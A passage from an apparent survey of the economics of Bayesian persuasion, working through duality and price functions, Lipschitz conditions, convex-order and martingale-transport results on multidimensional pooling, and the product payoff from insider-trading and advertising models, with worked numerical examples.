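If p is optimal, the previous inequality implies this one, with L the Lipschitz constant of p. The converse is a duality theorem that Gale published in 1967. Bounded steepness means that V̂ lies on or below the cone V̂(μ0) + L‖μ − μ0‖, which opens upwards from its tip at the prior. Since V̂ is concave and the cone is convex, a hyperplane separates them. It passes through the tip and is no steeper than the cone, so it corresponds to an L-Lipschitz price function. Prices therefore exist exactly when a small change in the mix of states cannot raise the sender's payoff at an unlimited rate.

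Bounded steepness is equivalent to strong duality only because prices must be Lipschitz. The 2019 draft allowed any continuous price, and Dworczak and Kolotilin could then prove only that bounded steepness is sufficient. In their counterexample to necessity, the prior puts half its mass at 0 and spreads the other half uniformly over [0, 1]. The sender's payoff is the average of √ω under the receiver's belief, so every signal earns the same and the best price is √ω. Moving the mass at 0 to 1/n changes the prior by 1/(2n) and raises the payoff by 1/(2√n). The ratio, √n, is unbounded, so bounded steepness fails even though an optimal price exists. The published version requires Lipschitz prices, which rules out √ω because its slope at zero is infinite. Dworczak and Kolotilin explain that they found no economic application that used the extra generality.

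### A value that no price reaches

The failure can also be more serious, as in the earlier example of a uniform state on [0, 1] and a sender who earns 1 only if the posterior mean is exactly 1. His value is 0, but every admissible continuous price function costs more than that. Consider the prices

p_n(ω) = max(0, 1 − n(1 − ω)) for n = 1, 2, 3, …

The functions p_n are never negative and equal 1 at ω = 1, so they are admissible. The graph of p_n is a triangle of height 1 over the interval [1 − 1/n, 1], so the stock costs the wholesaler 1/(2n). He pays 0.05 when n = 10 and 0.0005 when n = 1,000, and he can bring the cost as close to 0 as he likes by increasing n.

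A price function with Lipschitz constant n cannot give a lower dual value than p_n, because it must be at least 1 at ω = 1 and cannot fall faster than p_n as ω decreases from 1.

The steepness of V̂ also shows the failure. Moving all the states above 1 − ε to 1 shifts a mass of ε by an average distance of ε/2, so the prior changes by only ε²/2. The sender can then reveal the state 1 when it occurs, which raises his value from 0 to ε. The gain per unit of change is 2/ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks.

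A discontinuous price, equal to 1 at ω = 1 and 0 elsewhere, would satisfy the dual constraint without adding to the dual objective. The difficulty therefore comes from requiring prices to be continuous in the state. That requirement is reasonable in most problems, but this payoff is completely different when the receiver is certain that the state is 0.999 and when the receiver is certain that it is 1.

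### Why a Lipschitz payoff is enough

Bounded steepness is a property of V̂, which one usually knows only after solving the problem. Dworczak and Kolotilin therefore prove that if V itself is Lipschitz on the set of beliefs, V̂ is Lipschitz with the same constant. Optimal prices then exist for every prior.

The proof compares two priors, μ0 and η0. Starting from an optimal signal for μ0, it builds a signal for η0 that does almost as well. Simply shifting every posterior by η0 − μ0 can produce negative probabilities. For example, if the share of guilty defendants falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the prosecutor's posteriors of 0 and 1/2 would become −0.1 and 0.4.

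Instead, they use the optimal coupling of the two priors, which here turns each guilty defendant into an innocent one with probability 1/3. Applying the same change inside each posterior moves 1/2 to 1/3 and leaves 0 unchanged. The new posteriors average 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, which is the new prior. The average move is 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1, which equals the distance between the two priors.

The general case works the same way. Draw a state ω from a posterior μ, and then draw ω′ from the states that the coupling assigns to ω. The distribution of ω′ is the new posterior. The new posteriors average to η0 because the old ones averaged to μ0, and the average distance they move is at most the total cost of the coupling, ‖μ0 − η0‖. If V has Lipschitz constant L, the sender loses at most L‖μ0 − η0‖. Exchanging the roles of the two priors completes the proof. The bound on the sender's loss depends on the Lipschitz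 assumption. The judge does not convict at a belief of 1/3, so the prosecutor's modified signal would lead to no convictions, although his best signal for the new prior leads to conviction 40 percent of the time.

A Lipschitz payoff is sufficient for optimal prices to exist, but not necessary. The prosecutor's payoff has a jump, and so does the drug company's when the regulator has an approval threshold, yet both problems have optimal prices. The Lipschitz condition is stronger than Dizdar and Kovac's, but it applies to any persuasion problem, whatever the state space and the features of the belief that matter.

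When optimal prices exist, the familiar tests for whether full disclosure or no disclosure is optimal become necessary and sufficient. An optimal signal uses only beliefs at which V(μ) = ∫ p dμ. Full disclosure uses every belief δ_ω in the support of the prior, so p(ω) must equal V(δ_ω). Full disclosure is therefore optimal if and only if V(μ) is never above the average of V(δ_ω) under μ. No disclosure uses only the prior, so it is optimal if and only if V itself has a supporting hyperplane there. Without optimal prices, the second test can fail even when no disclosure is optimal. In the example where the payoff is positive only at a mean of 1, every signal has an expected payoff of 0, so no disclosure is optimal, but V has no supporting hyperplane at the uniform prior.

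### From prices of states to prices of means

Now suppose the state is a vector and the payoff is a Lipschitz function v(x) of the posterior mean. Then V is also Lipschitz, so optimal prices for states exist. But the set of states Ω may have gaps, and posterior means can fall in them. Comparing prices with v therefore requires prices on the whole set X of possible means, which is the smallest convex set containing Ω.

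As on a line, these prices should be convex, or the producer could sell for more by first pooling his states into means. The simplest way to obtain them is to let r(x) be the cost of the cheapest pool with mean x:

r(x) = min { ∫ p dμ : μ is a distribution on Ω with mean x }.

This function, the convex roof of p, is convex because mixing two pools gives a pool whose mean is the same mixture of their means. It is at least v everywhere because p is admissible. In the 2019 draft, Dworczak and Kolotilin also took it to be continuous, but it can be discontinuous in three or more dimensions, even if p is Lipschitz.

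Let r(x) be the lowest average price of any pool of states with mean x. This function can be discontinuous, as the following example shows. Let X be a solid cylinder of radius 1 whose height coordinate x₃ runs from −1 to 1, and let the sender's payoff be v(x) = |x₃|. The possible states are the points on the top and bottom rims and a single point w on the side at height 0. The prior gives w probability 1/2 and spreads the rest evenly over the rims. Since v is convex, full disclosure is optimal, and the price of each state must equal v there, which is 1 on the rims and 0 at w. The pool containing only w has mean w and price 0, so r(w) = 0. Any other point on the side at height 0 is the mean of only one pool, which consists of the rim states directly above and below it in equal parts and has average price 1. Hence r jumps from 1 to 0 at w, even though |x₃| is a convex extension of the same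 prices with slope at most 1.

Dworczak and Kolotilin repair the construction with supporting planes. For each mean x, they take the flattest plane that passes through (x, v(x)) and stays on or below r, and call its slope q(x). The new price function is the upper envelope of these planes. It is convex, never below v and never above r, so its dual objective value is no higher than p's.

It remains to bound the slopes. Suppose r(x) is above v(x) and the plane is not horizontal. The flattest plane must touch r at some point y directly downhill from x, since otherwise one could tilt it a little and make it flatter. If L is the Lipschitz constant of v, then

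v(x) − |q(x)|·|x − y| = r(y) ≥ v(y) ≥ v(x) − L|x − y|,

so |q(x)| ≤ L. The envelope is then L-Lipschitz and agrees with p on Ω. The function q is also the multiplier on the martingale constraint.

The difficulty never arises on a line, because the roof is Lipschitz whenever Ω contains the whole boundary of X, and the boundary of an interval is its two endpoints. In several dimensions, if v is not Lipschitz, the optimal prices for states sometimes have no continuous convex extension. The theorem therefore assumes more about v than the one-dimensional theorems do.

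### Guessing the support

A proof that prices exist may not show how to find them. Semyon Malamud and Andreas Schrimpf, who studied the same multidimensional problems at about the same time, complained that duality gives no recipe for finding a solution. Dworczak and Kolotilin concede that their theorem on prices for means does not directly show how to construct those prices, but they give a procedure for cases where v is continuously differentiable.

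Guess the set S of posterior means that the optimal signal induces. The prices then follow mechanically as the upper envelope of the tangents to v at the points of S:

p_S(ω) = max over x in S of [v(x) + ∇v(x)·(ω − x)].

Where Ω has gaps, the convex roof extends p_S to the rest of X. A signal with support S is optimal if and only if p_S is at least v everywhere and the signal sends each state only to means whose tangents attain the maximum at that state.

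A failed guess usually indicates what to change. Take the payoff v(x) = 3x² − 2x³ and a uniform state again, and suppose the guess is that the sender should reveal nothing, so that S contains only 1/2. The tangent to v at 1/2 is 3ω/2 − 1/4, which is negative at ω = 0, while v(0) = 0. The signal evidently needs some lower means. Now suppose the guess is that the sender should reveal all states below 1/2 and pool the rest at 3/4. The tangent at 3/4 is 9ω/8, which exceeds v at every positive state below 1/2. Those states would be worth more in the pool than revealed, so the pool is too small. The cutoff of 1/4 found earlier passes both tests.

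The procedure also works when the payoff depends on more than one moment. Suppose the state ω is uniform on [0, 1] and the sender wants the receiver to stay uncertain, so his payoff is the variance of her belief. With (ω, ω²) as a two-dimensional state, the payoff is v(x) = x₂ − x₁², where x₁ is the mean of ω and x₂ is the mean of ω². If the sender reveals nothing, S is the single point (1/2, 1/3), and the tangent plane there is x₂ − x₁ + 1/4. At the state (ω, ω²) this equals (ω − 1/2)², so the price of a state is its squared distance from the prior mean. The average price is 1/12, the variance of the prior. The plane exceeds v by (x₁ − 1/2)², which is never negative, so revealing nothing is optimal.

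One solution can be used to find all the others, because Dworczak and Kolotilin prove that every optimal signal induces only means at which this price function touches v. Here the two touch wherever x₁ = 1/2. The sender can therefore also tell the receiver how far the state is from 1/2, as long as he does not reveal which side it is on.

This partly answers the complaint. It replaces the search for a joint distribution of states and means with the search for a set, and it gives an exact test of each candidate. But somebody still has to propose the set, which may be a curve or a surface when the state is a vector. Malamud and Schrimpf help with that step by showing that, under a regularity condition on the prior and the payoff, some optimal signal does not randomise and the means it induces form a low-dimensional set. The two approaches are complementary, as Dworczak and Kolotilin say, and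 their tangents also yield general results about which states an optimal signal pools.

### When prices can be convex

The price functions for posterior means are convex, but a price function for a general V need not be. A recent result in transport theory identifies the property that makes the difference. Pramenković (2025), in *Weak Optimal Transport*, studies problems in which the cost C(x, μ) of a location x depends on the whole distribution μ of the states matched with it. In classical transport this cost is simply the average of c(x, ω) under μ. If x is a message, μ is the receiver's posterior. The laws of x and ω, ν and μ0, are both given, and C is lower semicontinuous and convex in μ. The dual is again to maximise ∫ ζ dν − ∫ p dμ0, where

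ζ(x) = inf over μ of [∫ p dμ + C(x, μ)].

Pramenković proves that one can restrict this dual to convex p for every pair of laws if and only if C(x, μ) never rises when μ becomes more dispersed in convex order. To prove sufficiency, one replaces p with its convex envelope, the largest convex function below it. This can only lower ∫ p dμ0. The envelope's value at ω is the lowest average of p over distributions with mean ω, so for any μ there is a more dispersed distribution under which the average of p is essentially the envelope's average under μ. C is no higher for that distribution, so ζ does not change. For necessity, suppose x takes only one value. The dual then expresses C(x, μ) as a supremum of terms ζ(x) − ∫ p dμ with p convex, and none of these terms rises as μ becomes more dispersed.

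For classical transport the condition says that c is concave in ω. The cost −x·ω satisfies it, which is why Brenier's potential is convex.

In this framework, the martingale constraint is a cost that is zero if μ has mean x and infinite otherwise. Spreading μ out does not change its mean, so this cost satisfies the condition. The duality then reproduces the feasibility theorem for signals.

A milder cost, |x − E[ω | x]|, measures how far a proposed distribution ν is from being feasible. The lowest average of this cost is

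max over convex, 1-Lipschitz φ of [∫ φ dν − ∫ φ dμ0],

and it equals the shortest Wasserstein distance from ν to any distribution below μ0 in convex order. Suppose the state is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and ν puts half its mass at −1 and half at 1. The function φ(x) = |x| gives 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. A coupling that matches x = 1 with the state 1 and half of the zeros has E[ω | x] = 2/3 there, and the mirror image holds at −1, so the bound of 1/3 is exact. Without the requirement that φ be convex, the same formula would give the distance from ν to the prior itself.

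Pramenković fixes the law of x, whereas the sender chooses it, but the first half of the argument still applies to the sender's dual when the states fill an interval. If V(μ) never falls as μ becomes more dispersed, replacing p with the largest convex function below it keeps the prices admissible and does not raise the dual objective. This covers every payoff that depends only on the mean, and the variance payoff above, whose price (ω − 1/2)² is convex. If V(μ) is instead the average under μ of a strictly concave Lipschitz function f of the state, every signal gives the sender the same expected payoff. When the prior has full support, the only optimal price function is then f, which is not convex.

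Pramenković also shows that an optimal convex p exists if C satisfies a mild continuity condition and is at most an integrable function of x plus the μ-average of an integrable function of ω. The martingale constraint violates this bound because its cost can be infinite, and he cites an example of a martingale problem with no integrable optimal potential. If the finite cost |x − E[ω | x]| replaces the constraint, an optimal convex price function exists.

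## Which states are pooled in several dimensions, 2022 to 2026

When the state is a number, an optimal signal divides the line into intervals, but when the state is a vector, a pool may be a polygon, a line segment or a scattered set of points, and no integral condition determines where it must end. The price function identifies some of these borders. Dworczak and Kolotilin's results on them assume that the sender's payoff v is continuously differentiable, and two of the results also assume that the prior has a density on a compact convex set of states.

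### Where the price function is affine

Recall that the price function p is the upper envelope of the tangents to v at the posterior means where p touches v. Call the set of those means S. For x in S, let Γ_x be the set of states at which the tangent at x is the highest:

Γ_x = {ω : p(ω) = v(x) + ∇v(x)·(ω − x)}.

An optimal signal sends to each x only states in this slice of the contact set.

Each Γ_x is convex. If p meets the tangent plane at two states, then p lies on or below the plane between them, because p is convex. Since p is never below the plane, the two coincide along the whole segment, so p is affine on Γ_x. If two such regions overlap in their relative interiors (the interior of a region within the smallest line, plane or higher-dimensional flat that contains it), then two affine functions that never exceed p both touch it at an interior point of a set where p is affine, so the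 two regions must be the same. A state can belong to two different regions only if two different planes support p there. At such a state p has a kink, and the kinks of a convex function have zero probability under a prior with a density. The price function thus divides the states into convex regions, and no optimal signal pools states from different regions.

For example, let the state be uniform on the unit square and let v(x) = x₁² − x₂². The sender gains when the receiver is well informed about the first coordinate and poorly informed about the second. If he reveals ω₁ and nothing about ω₂, the posterior means are the points (ω₁, 1/2), and the tangents at these points have the upper envelope

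p(ω) = ω₁² + 1/4 − ω₂.

This exceeds v(ω) by (ω₂ − 1/2)², so the signal is optimal. The function p is affine along vertical lines and strictly convex in every other direction, so the regions are vertical segments, each with zero probability.

The curvature of v limits the dimension of a pool. A pool extends on both sides of its mean x in every direction it spans. Along each of these directions, p is affine, never below v, and equal to v at x, so v cannot curve upwards at x. If the state has n dimensions and the matrix of second derivatives of v at x has k positive eigenvalues, the pool therefore has at most n − k dimensions. In *Persuasion by Dimension Reduction*, Malamud and Schrimpf (2021) describe the set of posterior means, which has as many dimensions as there are directions in which the sender is risk-loving. They conclude that every pool in several dimensions has zero volume. This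 conclusion requires at least one risk-loving direction, since a sender with a strictly concave payoff reveals nothing and pools the whole state space.

### When each region has one message

If each region contains a single posterior mean, the sender only has to announce the region. Dworczak and Kolotilin's theorem 7 gives a condition on v that guarantees this. There must be no two distinct points x and y such that

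- v has the same tangent plane at x and at y, and
- the straight segment joining the graph of v at x to the graph at y is nowhere below v.

Under this condition exactly one signal is optimal, and its pools are convex.

To see why, suppose that an optimal signal could send the same state to either x or y. At almost every state p is differentiable, so the tangent planes to v at x and y both equal the tangent plane to p at that state, and x and y lie in the same region. Between x and y, p is affine and never below v, and it equals v at both ends, which the condition rules out. Almost every state therefore has only one permitted message.

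Malamud and Schrimpf had earlier obtained convex pools under a stronger condition, that v never has the same gradient at two different points. In one dimension, this condition forces v to be strictly convex or strictly concave, because a continuous derivative that never repeats a value is strictly monotone. The sender then reveals everything or nothing. The earlier payoff 3x² − 2x³ violates the stronger condition because it has equal slopes at x and 1 − x. It satisfies the weaker condition because no line is tangent to the graph of a cubic at two points, so the optimal signal found earlier for a uniform state is the only one. In several dimensions, the stronger condition also allows payoffs that are neither convex nor concave, such as x₁² − x₂², whose gradient (2x₁, −2x₂) never repeats.

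The payoff v(x) = −x₁² fails both tests, since all points with the same first coordinate share a tangent plane and v is constant between them. With a uniform state on the square, the sender must keep the receiver's estimate of ω₁ at 1/2 but does not care what she learns about ω₂. He could tell her whether ω₂ is between 1/4 and 3/4, and the message "no" would then pool two separate strips. Dworczak and Kolotilin also give a slightly weaker condition that cannot be relaxed further, because whenever it fails, there is a prior for which some optimal signal has pools that are not convex.

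### Several messages from one region

When the state is one-dimensional, bi-pooling ensures that the sender never needs more than two posterior means from one region. Theorem 8 extends this to several dimensions by showing that, under some optimal signal, in almost every region no posterior mean is a mixture of the others.

Because the price function is affine within a region, the sender earns the same however he distributes the region's states among the means in S. From all the optimal signals, Dworczak and Kolotilin choose one that minimises the average norm of the posterior mean. If one mean were a mixture of others, the sender could merge parts of those other messages into it. His payoff would not change, but the average norm would fall.

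On a line, at most two points can satisfy the condition, because any third point lies between two others. In the plane there is no such bound, since no point of a circle is a mixture of other points of the circle. Dworczak and Kolotilin show that the sender may indeed need infinitely many means from one region, and a disc provides a simple case. Let the state be uniform on the disc of radius 1 and let

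v(x) = −(|x|² − 4/9)².

The payoff is never positive, and it is zero only when the posterior mean is 2/3 from the centre. The sender can achieve zero by revealing the state's direction from the centre but not its distance, because the average distance is 2/3 in every direction. A posterior mean is never farther from the centre than the average distance of the states pooled into it, and the two are equal only if all those states lie in the same direction. Every optimal signal must therefore reveal the direction, and the posterior means form a circle of radius 2/3.

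The price function in this problem is p = 0, and its only region is the whole disc. This allows pooling states that lie in different directions, but no optimal signal does so. The extra restriction comes from feasibility, because pooling different directions would bring some posterior means too close to the centre. Dworczak and Kolotilin concede that the regions may be "unnecessarily coarse". They suggest that n + 1 posterior means per region might be enough if the regions were the finest possible, but they leave the question open.

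### Borders that no signal can cross

The finer regions come from work on martingale transport that involves no payoff. De March and Touzi (2017), in *Irreducible convex paving for decomposition of multi-dimensional martingale transport plans*, start from a feasible distribution ν of posterior means and ask which states a signal with that distribution could send to x. On a line, the barriers give the answer, and the integral condition for convex order locates them. That condition works because the functions |x − t|, for each number t, generate all convex functions on a line, and no family as simple exists in higher dimensions.

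De March and Touzi solve this by comparing all the martingale couplings of ν and μ0. For each coupling and each posterior mean x, they consider the smallest closed convex set containing the states that the coupling matches with x. They prove that a single coupling makes this set as large as possible at almost every x. The relative interiors of these largest sets are called irreducible components, and they partition the space. Under any coupling, the states matched with x lie in the component containing x or on its boundary. In the disc example, the components that matter are the radii without their endpoints, and each contains one posterior mean.

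On a line, the distribution of the states behind each component's messages is the same under every coupling. De March and Touzi show that this can fail in the plane because of the boundaries between components. Suppose the state is (0, 0) with probability 1/2, (2, 0) with probability 1/4, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) with probability 1/8 each, and the posterior mean must be (0, 0) or (1, 0) with probability 1/2 each. One suitable signal reveals the state (0, 0) and pools the other three. Another pools (0, 1), (0, −1) and half of the mass at (0, 0) into one message, and (2, 0) with the rest of (0, 0) into the other. Under an earlier definition by Ghoussoub, Kim and Lim, these two signals have different components. The components of De March and Touzi depend only on ν and the prior, and here they are the open segment from (0, −1) to (0, 1) and the open triangle with vertices (0, −1), (0, 1) and (2,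 0). The segment is an edge of the triangle, so the states on it can go to either message.

### Fusions and power diagrams

As on a line, one can also study optimal pools without prices, through the extreme points of the feasible set. *The Extreme Points of Fusions*, by Kleiner, Moldovanu, Strack and Whitmeyer, defines a fusion as a distribution below the prior in convex order. If the prior has a density and an extreme fusion has finitely many posterior means, one can divide the states into convex cells so that the signal never pools across cells and the means within each cell are affinely independent (no mean lies in the smallest flat containing the others). A cell in n dimensions therefore has at most n + 1 means.

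The paper also shows that a fusion with finitely many means is the unique optimum for some Lipschitz payoff if and only if, for some power diagram, it is the only distribution on those means that is feasible cell by cell. A power diagram has finitely many sites s_i with weights w_i, and assigns each point ω to the site for which |ω − s_i|² − w_i is smallest. The term |ω|² is the same for every site, so cell i is where the affine function 2s_i·ω − |s_i|² + w_i is largest. The cells are therefore the regions on which a convex function with finitely many affine pieces, such as a price function, is affine. The same cells appear in ordinary transport with squared distance when a continuous distribution is moved to finitely many points.

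The cells of the power diagram can again be coarser than the actual pools. In one of the paper's examples, the state is uniform on the rectangle [0, 2] × [0, 1]. The sender pools the right half at (3/2, 1/2) and induces four means in the left half, at (3/8, 1/4), (5/8, 1/4), (3/8, 3/4) and (5/8, 3/4). The price function max(0, ω₁ − 1) is affine on the whole left square. The four means there are affinely dependent, but their weights are still fixed. The average height in the square is 1/2, so half of its mass must go to the two means at height 1/4. The lower half of the square is the only set with that much mass and an average height of 1/4, so the square splits into two rectangles with two means each.

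Some extreme points are not the unique optimum for any Lipschitz payoff. In another example, the signal still pools the right half, but it pools the lower left quarter at (1/2, 1/4) and splits the upper left quarter between (1/2, 7/10) and (1/2, 8/10). A price function for this signal would have to be affine on each of the three rectangles. Since it is affine along the edge of the right half, the two left-hand pieces have the same vertical slope. They also agree along their common border, so they are one affine function. The sender would then do equally well by merging some of the mass at heights 1/4 and 8/10 into the mean at 7/10.

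For a receiver with finitely many actions, the cells lead to a simple formula. Some optimal signal divides the states into convex cells P and solves an unconstrained problem in each, so that the sender earns

Σ μ0(P) · (concave closure of v on P, at the mean of P).

In the drug problem with a threshold of 0.7, the cells are [0, 0.4] and [0.4, 1], and the formula gives the optimum, 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.6.

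### At most d + 1 means

In *Convex Order and Moment Persuasion*, Xin Wang combines the two lines of work. The main theorem allows infinitely many posterior means and priors without a density, but it requires the prior to give zero probability to the union of the relative boundaries of all components that are not single points. Under this condition, ν is an extreme point if and only if its posterior means are affinely independent within almost every component. Almost every component of dimension d therefore has at most d + 1 means, which confirms Dworczak and Kolotilin's suggestion whenever an extreme optimal ν meets the condition.

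For necessity, suppose the means in one component are affinely dependent. If there are finitely many of them, there are numbers b_i, not all zero, with Σ b_i = 0 and Σ b_i x_i = 0. Adding the same small multiple of b_i to the probability of each x_i, or subtracting it, leaves the total probability and the average unchanged. Both changes are feasible because some signal with the distribution ν sends states from every part of the component to every mean, so every convex-order inequality that the change could violate has slack in proportion to the change. As with three posterior means on a line, ν is therefore not extreme.

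Conversely, suppose ν is the average of two feasible distributions. Both use only the means of ν, and neither moves mass between ν's components. The means in each component are affinely independent, so only one set of weights on them gives the average fixed by the prior. Both distributions therefore equal ν.

A single signal may pool states only within cells narrower than the components. Wang places three posterior means in three thin, disjoint tubes inside a triangle. One signal pools states only within each tube, but another signal with the same ν mixes states from all three, so the tubes belong to one component. The three means must then be jointly affinely independent, whereas the cells in *The Extreme Points of Fusions* could be the separate tubes.

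### Four states on the corners of a square

Wang illustrates the components with an example in which the state is one of the four corners of the unit square. The probabilities are 1/12 for (0, 0), 5/24 for (0, 1), 11/24 for (1, 0) and 1/4 for (1, 1). Only one signal produces the following four posterior means, each with probability 1/4.

| Posterior mean | States behind it | Component |
|---|---|---|
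| (1/3, 1/3) | (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), equally likely | Open triangle with these corners |
| (1/2, 1/2) | (0, 1) and (1, 0), equally likely | Open diagonal between them |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | Single point |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Single point |

The signal is unique because a corner can only be the mean of itself, and a point in a triangle or on a segment is a weighted average of the corners in only one way.

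The boundary condition fails because the corners of the triangle have three quarters of the prior probability. If it held, one could check feasibility separately for each component by comparing ν with the prior inside it. Here the open triangle contains a posterior mean with probability 1/4 but no states. The state (1, 0) has probability 11/24, but the posterior mean (1, 0) has probability only 1/4, because the rest of that state's mass goes to the triangle and the diagonal. Only (1, 1), which is not on the boundary of the triangle or the diagonal, has the same probability under the prior and ν.

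This ν is still an extreme point. The only change of weights that preserves the total and the average moves mass from (1/2, 1/2) to (1/3, 1/3) and (1, 1), or the reverse. The message (1, 1) already has all the mass of its state, so only the reverse is possible, and ν cannot be the average of two others.

Without the boundary condition, affine independence within components is still necessary but no longer sufficient. In Wang's counterexample, the state is uniform on the square with probability 1/5 and is the midpoint of each side with probability 1/5. Let ν put 3/5 at the centre and 1/10 at each midpoint. Each of the five means is alone in its component, so ν satisfies affine independence. Yet ν is the average of two feasible distributions, one that reveals nothing and one that reveals every midpoint and pools the rest at the centre. The sender can increase or decrease the mass at the midpoints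 because they lie on the boundary of the centre's component.

For a prior with a density, the condition always holds on a line. It holds in the plane if the union of the boundaries is measurable. In three or more dimensions, David Larman constructed a family of disjoint line segments whose set of endpoints has positive volume, so a convex partition can violate the condition. Nobody knows whether such a partition can consist of the components of an actual ν.

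### Why the pools cannot be found state by state

These results describe a given extreme point, but the components depend on ν, so the sender cannot use them to decide in advance where to draw the borders. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, explain why some related problems are easier. They maximise a linear payoff over the distributions that a given μ dominates, in an order defined by a family of test functions, as convex functions define convex order. They prove that the maximum is affine in μ for every payoff if and only if the pointwise minimum of any two test functions is also a test function. This property is also equivalent to being able to describe the solutions by treating each starting point separately.

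The smaller of two concave functions is concave, so in choosing a mean-preserving spread of μ, the solver can spread each point separately, using the concave closure of the payoff. The smaller of two convex functions need not be convex (the smaller of ω and 1 − ω peaks in the middle), so a sender who chooses a mean-preserving contraction of the prior cannot treat each state separately. In the prosecutor's problem, the conviction rate is 0 if all defendants are innocent and 1 if all are guilty. If the value were affine in the prior, the rate would be 0.3 when 30 percent are guilty. The prosecutor obtains 0.6, because the number of innocent defendants he can get convicted depends on how many guilty ones he can pool them with.

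## The product payoff, 1994 to 2026

Unlike most payoffs with two-dimensional states, v(x) = x₁x₂ has optimal pools that can be described in detail. The product is convex in directions where both coordinates rise together and concave where one rises as the other falls, so the sender wants to reveal some information and withhold some. The problem first appeared in finance, in a model with no sender, and several groups have since solved it in different forms.

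### Why the product covers every quadratic payoff

Suppose the payoff is any quadratic form in two posterior means. Dworczak and Kolotilin point out that a rotation of the coordinates turns it into λ₁y₁² + λ₂y₂². Unless the coefficients have opposite signs, v is convex or concave, and the sender reveals everything or nothing. If λ₁ > 0 > λ₂, the form factors:

λ₁y₁² − |λ₂|y₂² = (√λ₁ y₁ + √|λ₂| y₂)(√λ₁ y₁ − √|λ₂| y₂).

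If the two factors are the new coordinates, the payoff is their product. This change of coordinates does not alter the problem, because the mean of a linear function of the state is the same function of the mean state. For example, the earlier payoff x₁² − x₂² is the product of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂.

### An insider and the market makers

In 1985 Albert Kyle modelled a trader who knows what an asset is worth and deals with market makers who do not. He assumed normal distributions and looked for linear equilibria. Rochet and Vila (1994), in *Insider Trading without Normality*, dropped both restrictions. In their version, noise traders order a quantity ω₁ for reasons of their own, the asset will be worth ω₂, and the insider knows both numbers. He orders Q. Market makers see only the total, x₁ = ω₁ + Q, and competition makes them quote the price x₂ = E[ω₂ | x₁]. The insider's profit is

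Q(ω₂ − x₂) = −(ω₁ − x₁)(ω₂ − x₂).

Given a price schedule x₂ = f(x₁), the insider chooses the point on its graph that maximizes this profit. His first-order condition is ω₂ − f(x₁) = f′(x₁)Q. The left side averages to zero over the states that lead to the same total order, so E[Q | x₁] = 0 wherever f′ is not zero. Rochet and Vila (1991) explain why in the working-paper version, *Insider Trading and Market Manipulations*. If market makers expected the insider to buy, they would want to buy too, which would raise the price.

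It follows that E[ω₁ | x₁] = x₁, so x is the posterior mean of ω in both coordinates. Although nobody designed it, the total order is therefore a signal that satisfies the martingale constraint.

Rochet and Vila prove that, if the prior has a continuous density, exactly one equilibrium exists, whereas similar signalling models usually have many. Their proof shows that the equilibrium schedule minimises the insider's expected profit over all price schedules. If a planner raises the price slightly at one total order, the insider's expected profit falls in proportion to E[Q | x₁] at that order. At a minimum this expectation must be zero, which is also the equilibrium condition.

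### Baits and switches

*Optimal Information Disclosure* (Rayo and Segal, 2010) derives the product payoff from a model of advertising. A platform knows an advertisement's value to a user, ω₁, and its profit per click, ω₂. The user clicks if the expected value, x₁, exceeds her opportunity cost, which is uniform on [0, 1]. She therefore clicks with probability x₁, and the platform earns x₁x₂ on average.

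Suppose one advertisement has value 0.8 and profit 0.2, another has value 0.2 and profit 0.8, and the two are equally likely. The platform earns 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if it reveals which advertisement it is showing and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if it does not. Rayo and Segal call the valuable advertisement the bait and the profitable one the switch.

In general, let two messages have probabilities a and b and posterior means x and y. Merging them changes the sender's expected payoff by

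−[ab/(a + b)] (x₁ − y₁)(x₂ − y₂).

Merging two messages raises the expected payoff whenever the posterior mean of one is higher in one coordinate and lower in the other, so an optimal signal with finitely many messages contains no such pair. Its posterior means form a monotone set, meaning that (x₁ − y₁)(x₂ − y₂) ≥ 0 for any two posterior means x and y.

With infinitely many messages, each may have zero probability, but the same conclusion follows from the price function p. Let y be a posterior mean that the signal uses. The tangent to v at y has the value x₁x₂ − (x₁ − y₁)(x₂ − y₂) at x, so it is above v there if (x₁ − y₁)(x₂ − y₂) is negative. Since p is never below this tangent, p(x) > v(x), and an optimal signal cannot use x.

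By the same formula, splitting a message into two raises the payoff if one new mean is higher than the other in both coordinates. Such a split is possible whenever the pooled states do not all lie on one line. The states in an optimal pool therefore lie on a line that does not slope upwards.

In a 2009 draft that assumes finitely many advertisements, Rayo and Segal add that the segments joining pooled advertisements never cross. If no three advertisements lie on a line, each message pools at most two, and the advertisements divide into baits, switches and those that the platform always reveals. Choosing how often to pool each pair is then a concave maximisation problem with linear constraints, but the objective has no derivative where a message has probability zero. Rayo and Segal suggest first requiring every possible pair to pool with at least a small probability ε, and then letting ε shrink.

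They also let the platform care about users. The user's expected surplus is x₁²/2, so if the platform gives it weight w, the objective is x₁(x₂ + wx₁/2), which is again a product. The optimal signal becomes more informative as w grows. If the platform can instead tax or subsidise clicks, full disclosure is optimal under the best taxes and subsidies.

### One problem and its dual

Rochet and Vila chose a price schedule, whereas Rayo and Segal chose a signal. Kramkov and Xu (2019), in *An optimal transport problem with backward martingale constraints motivated by insider trading*, showed how the two choices are related. They minimise the average of

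c(x, ω) = (ω₁ − x₁)(ω₂ − x₂)

over all couplings that have the prior μ0 as the law of ω and satisfy E[ω | x] = x. This is the Bregman cost of the product payoff, the gap between v at ω and the tangent to v at x. By the martingale constraint, its average is E[ω₁ω₂] − E[x₁x₂], so a signal that minimises it maximises the sender's payoff. The cost is also the insider's profit with the sign reversed. As with squared distance, signals with the same law of x all cost the same.

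In the dual problem, one chooses a maximal monotone set G, which is a rising curve, possibly with vertical and horizontal stretches, that no further point can join without breaking monotonicity. Each state then has the price

p(ω) = ω₁ω₂ − min over x in G of (ω₁ − x₁)(ω₂ − x₂),

and the best G makes the average price as low as possible. The graph of Rochet and Vila's equilibrium schedule is such a curve, and the price of a state is ω₁ω₂ plus the insider's profit in that state. Their planner, who minimises the insider's expected profit, is thus solving the sender's dual problem.

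Kramkov and Xu prove that both problems have solutions with equal values for every prior with finite variances, even if it has atoms or unbounded support. A coupling is optimal if and only if some G contains its posterior means and each state ω goes to a point x of G where its cost is lowest. Geometrically, a hyperbola centred at ω touches G at x. Where the price p is differentiable and the optimal message x is unique, x₁ = ∂p/∂ω₂ and x₂ = ∂p/∂ω₁. As in Brenier's theorem, the map comes from the gradient of a convex function, here with the coordinates swapped.

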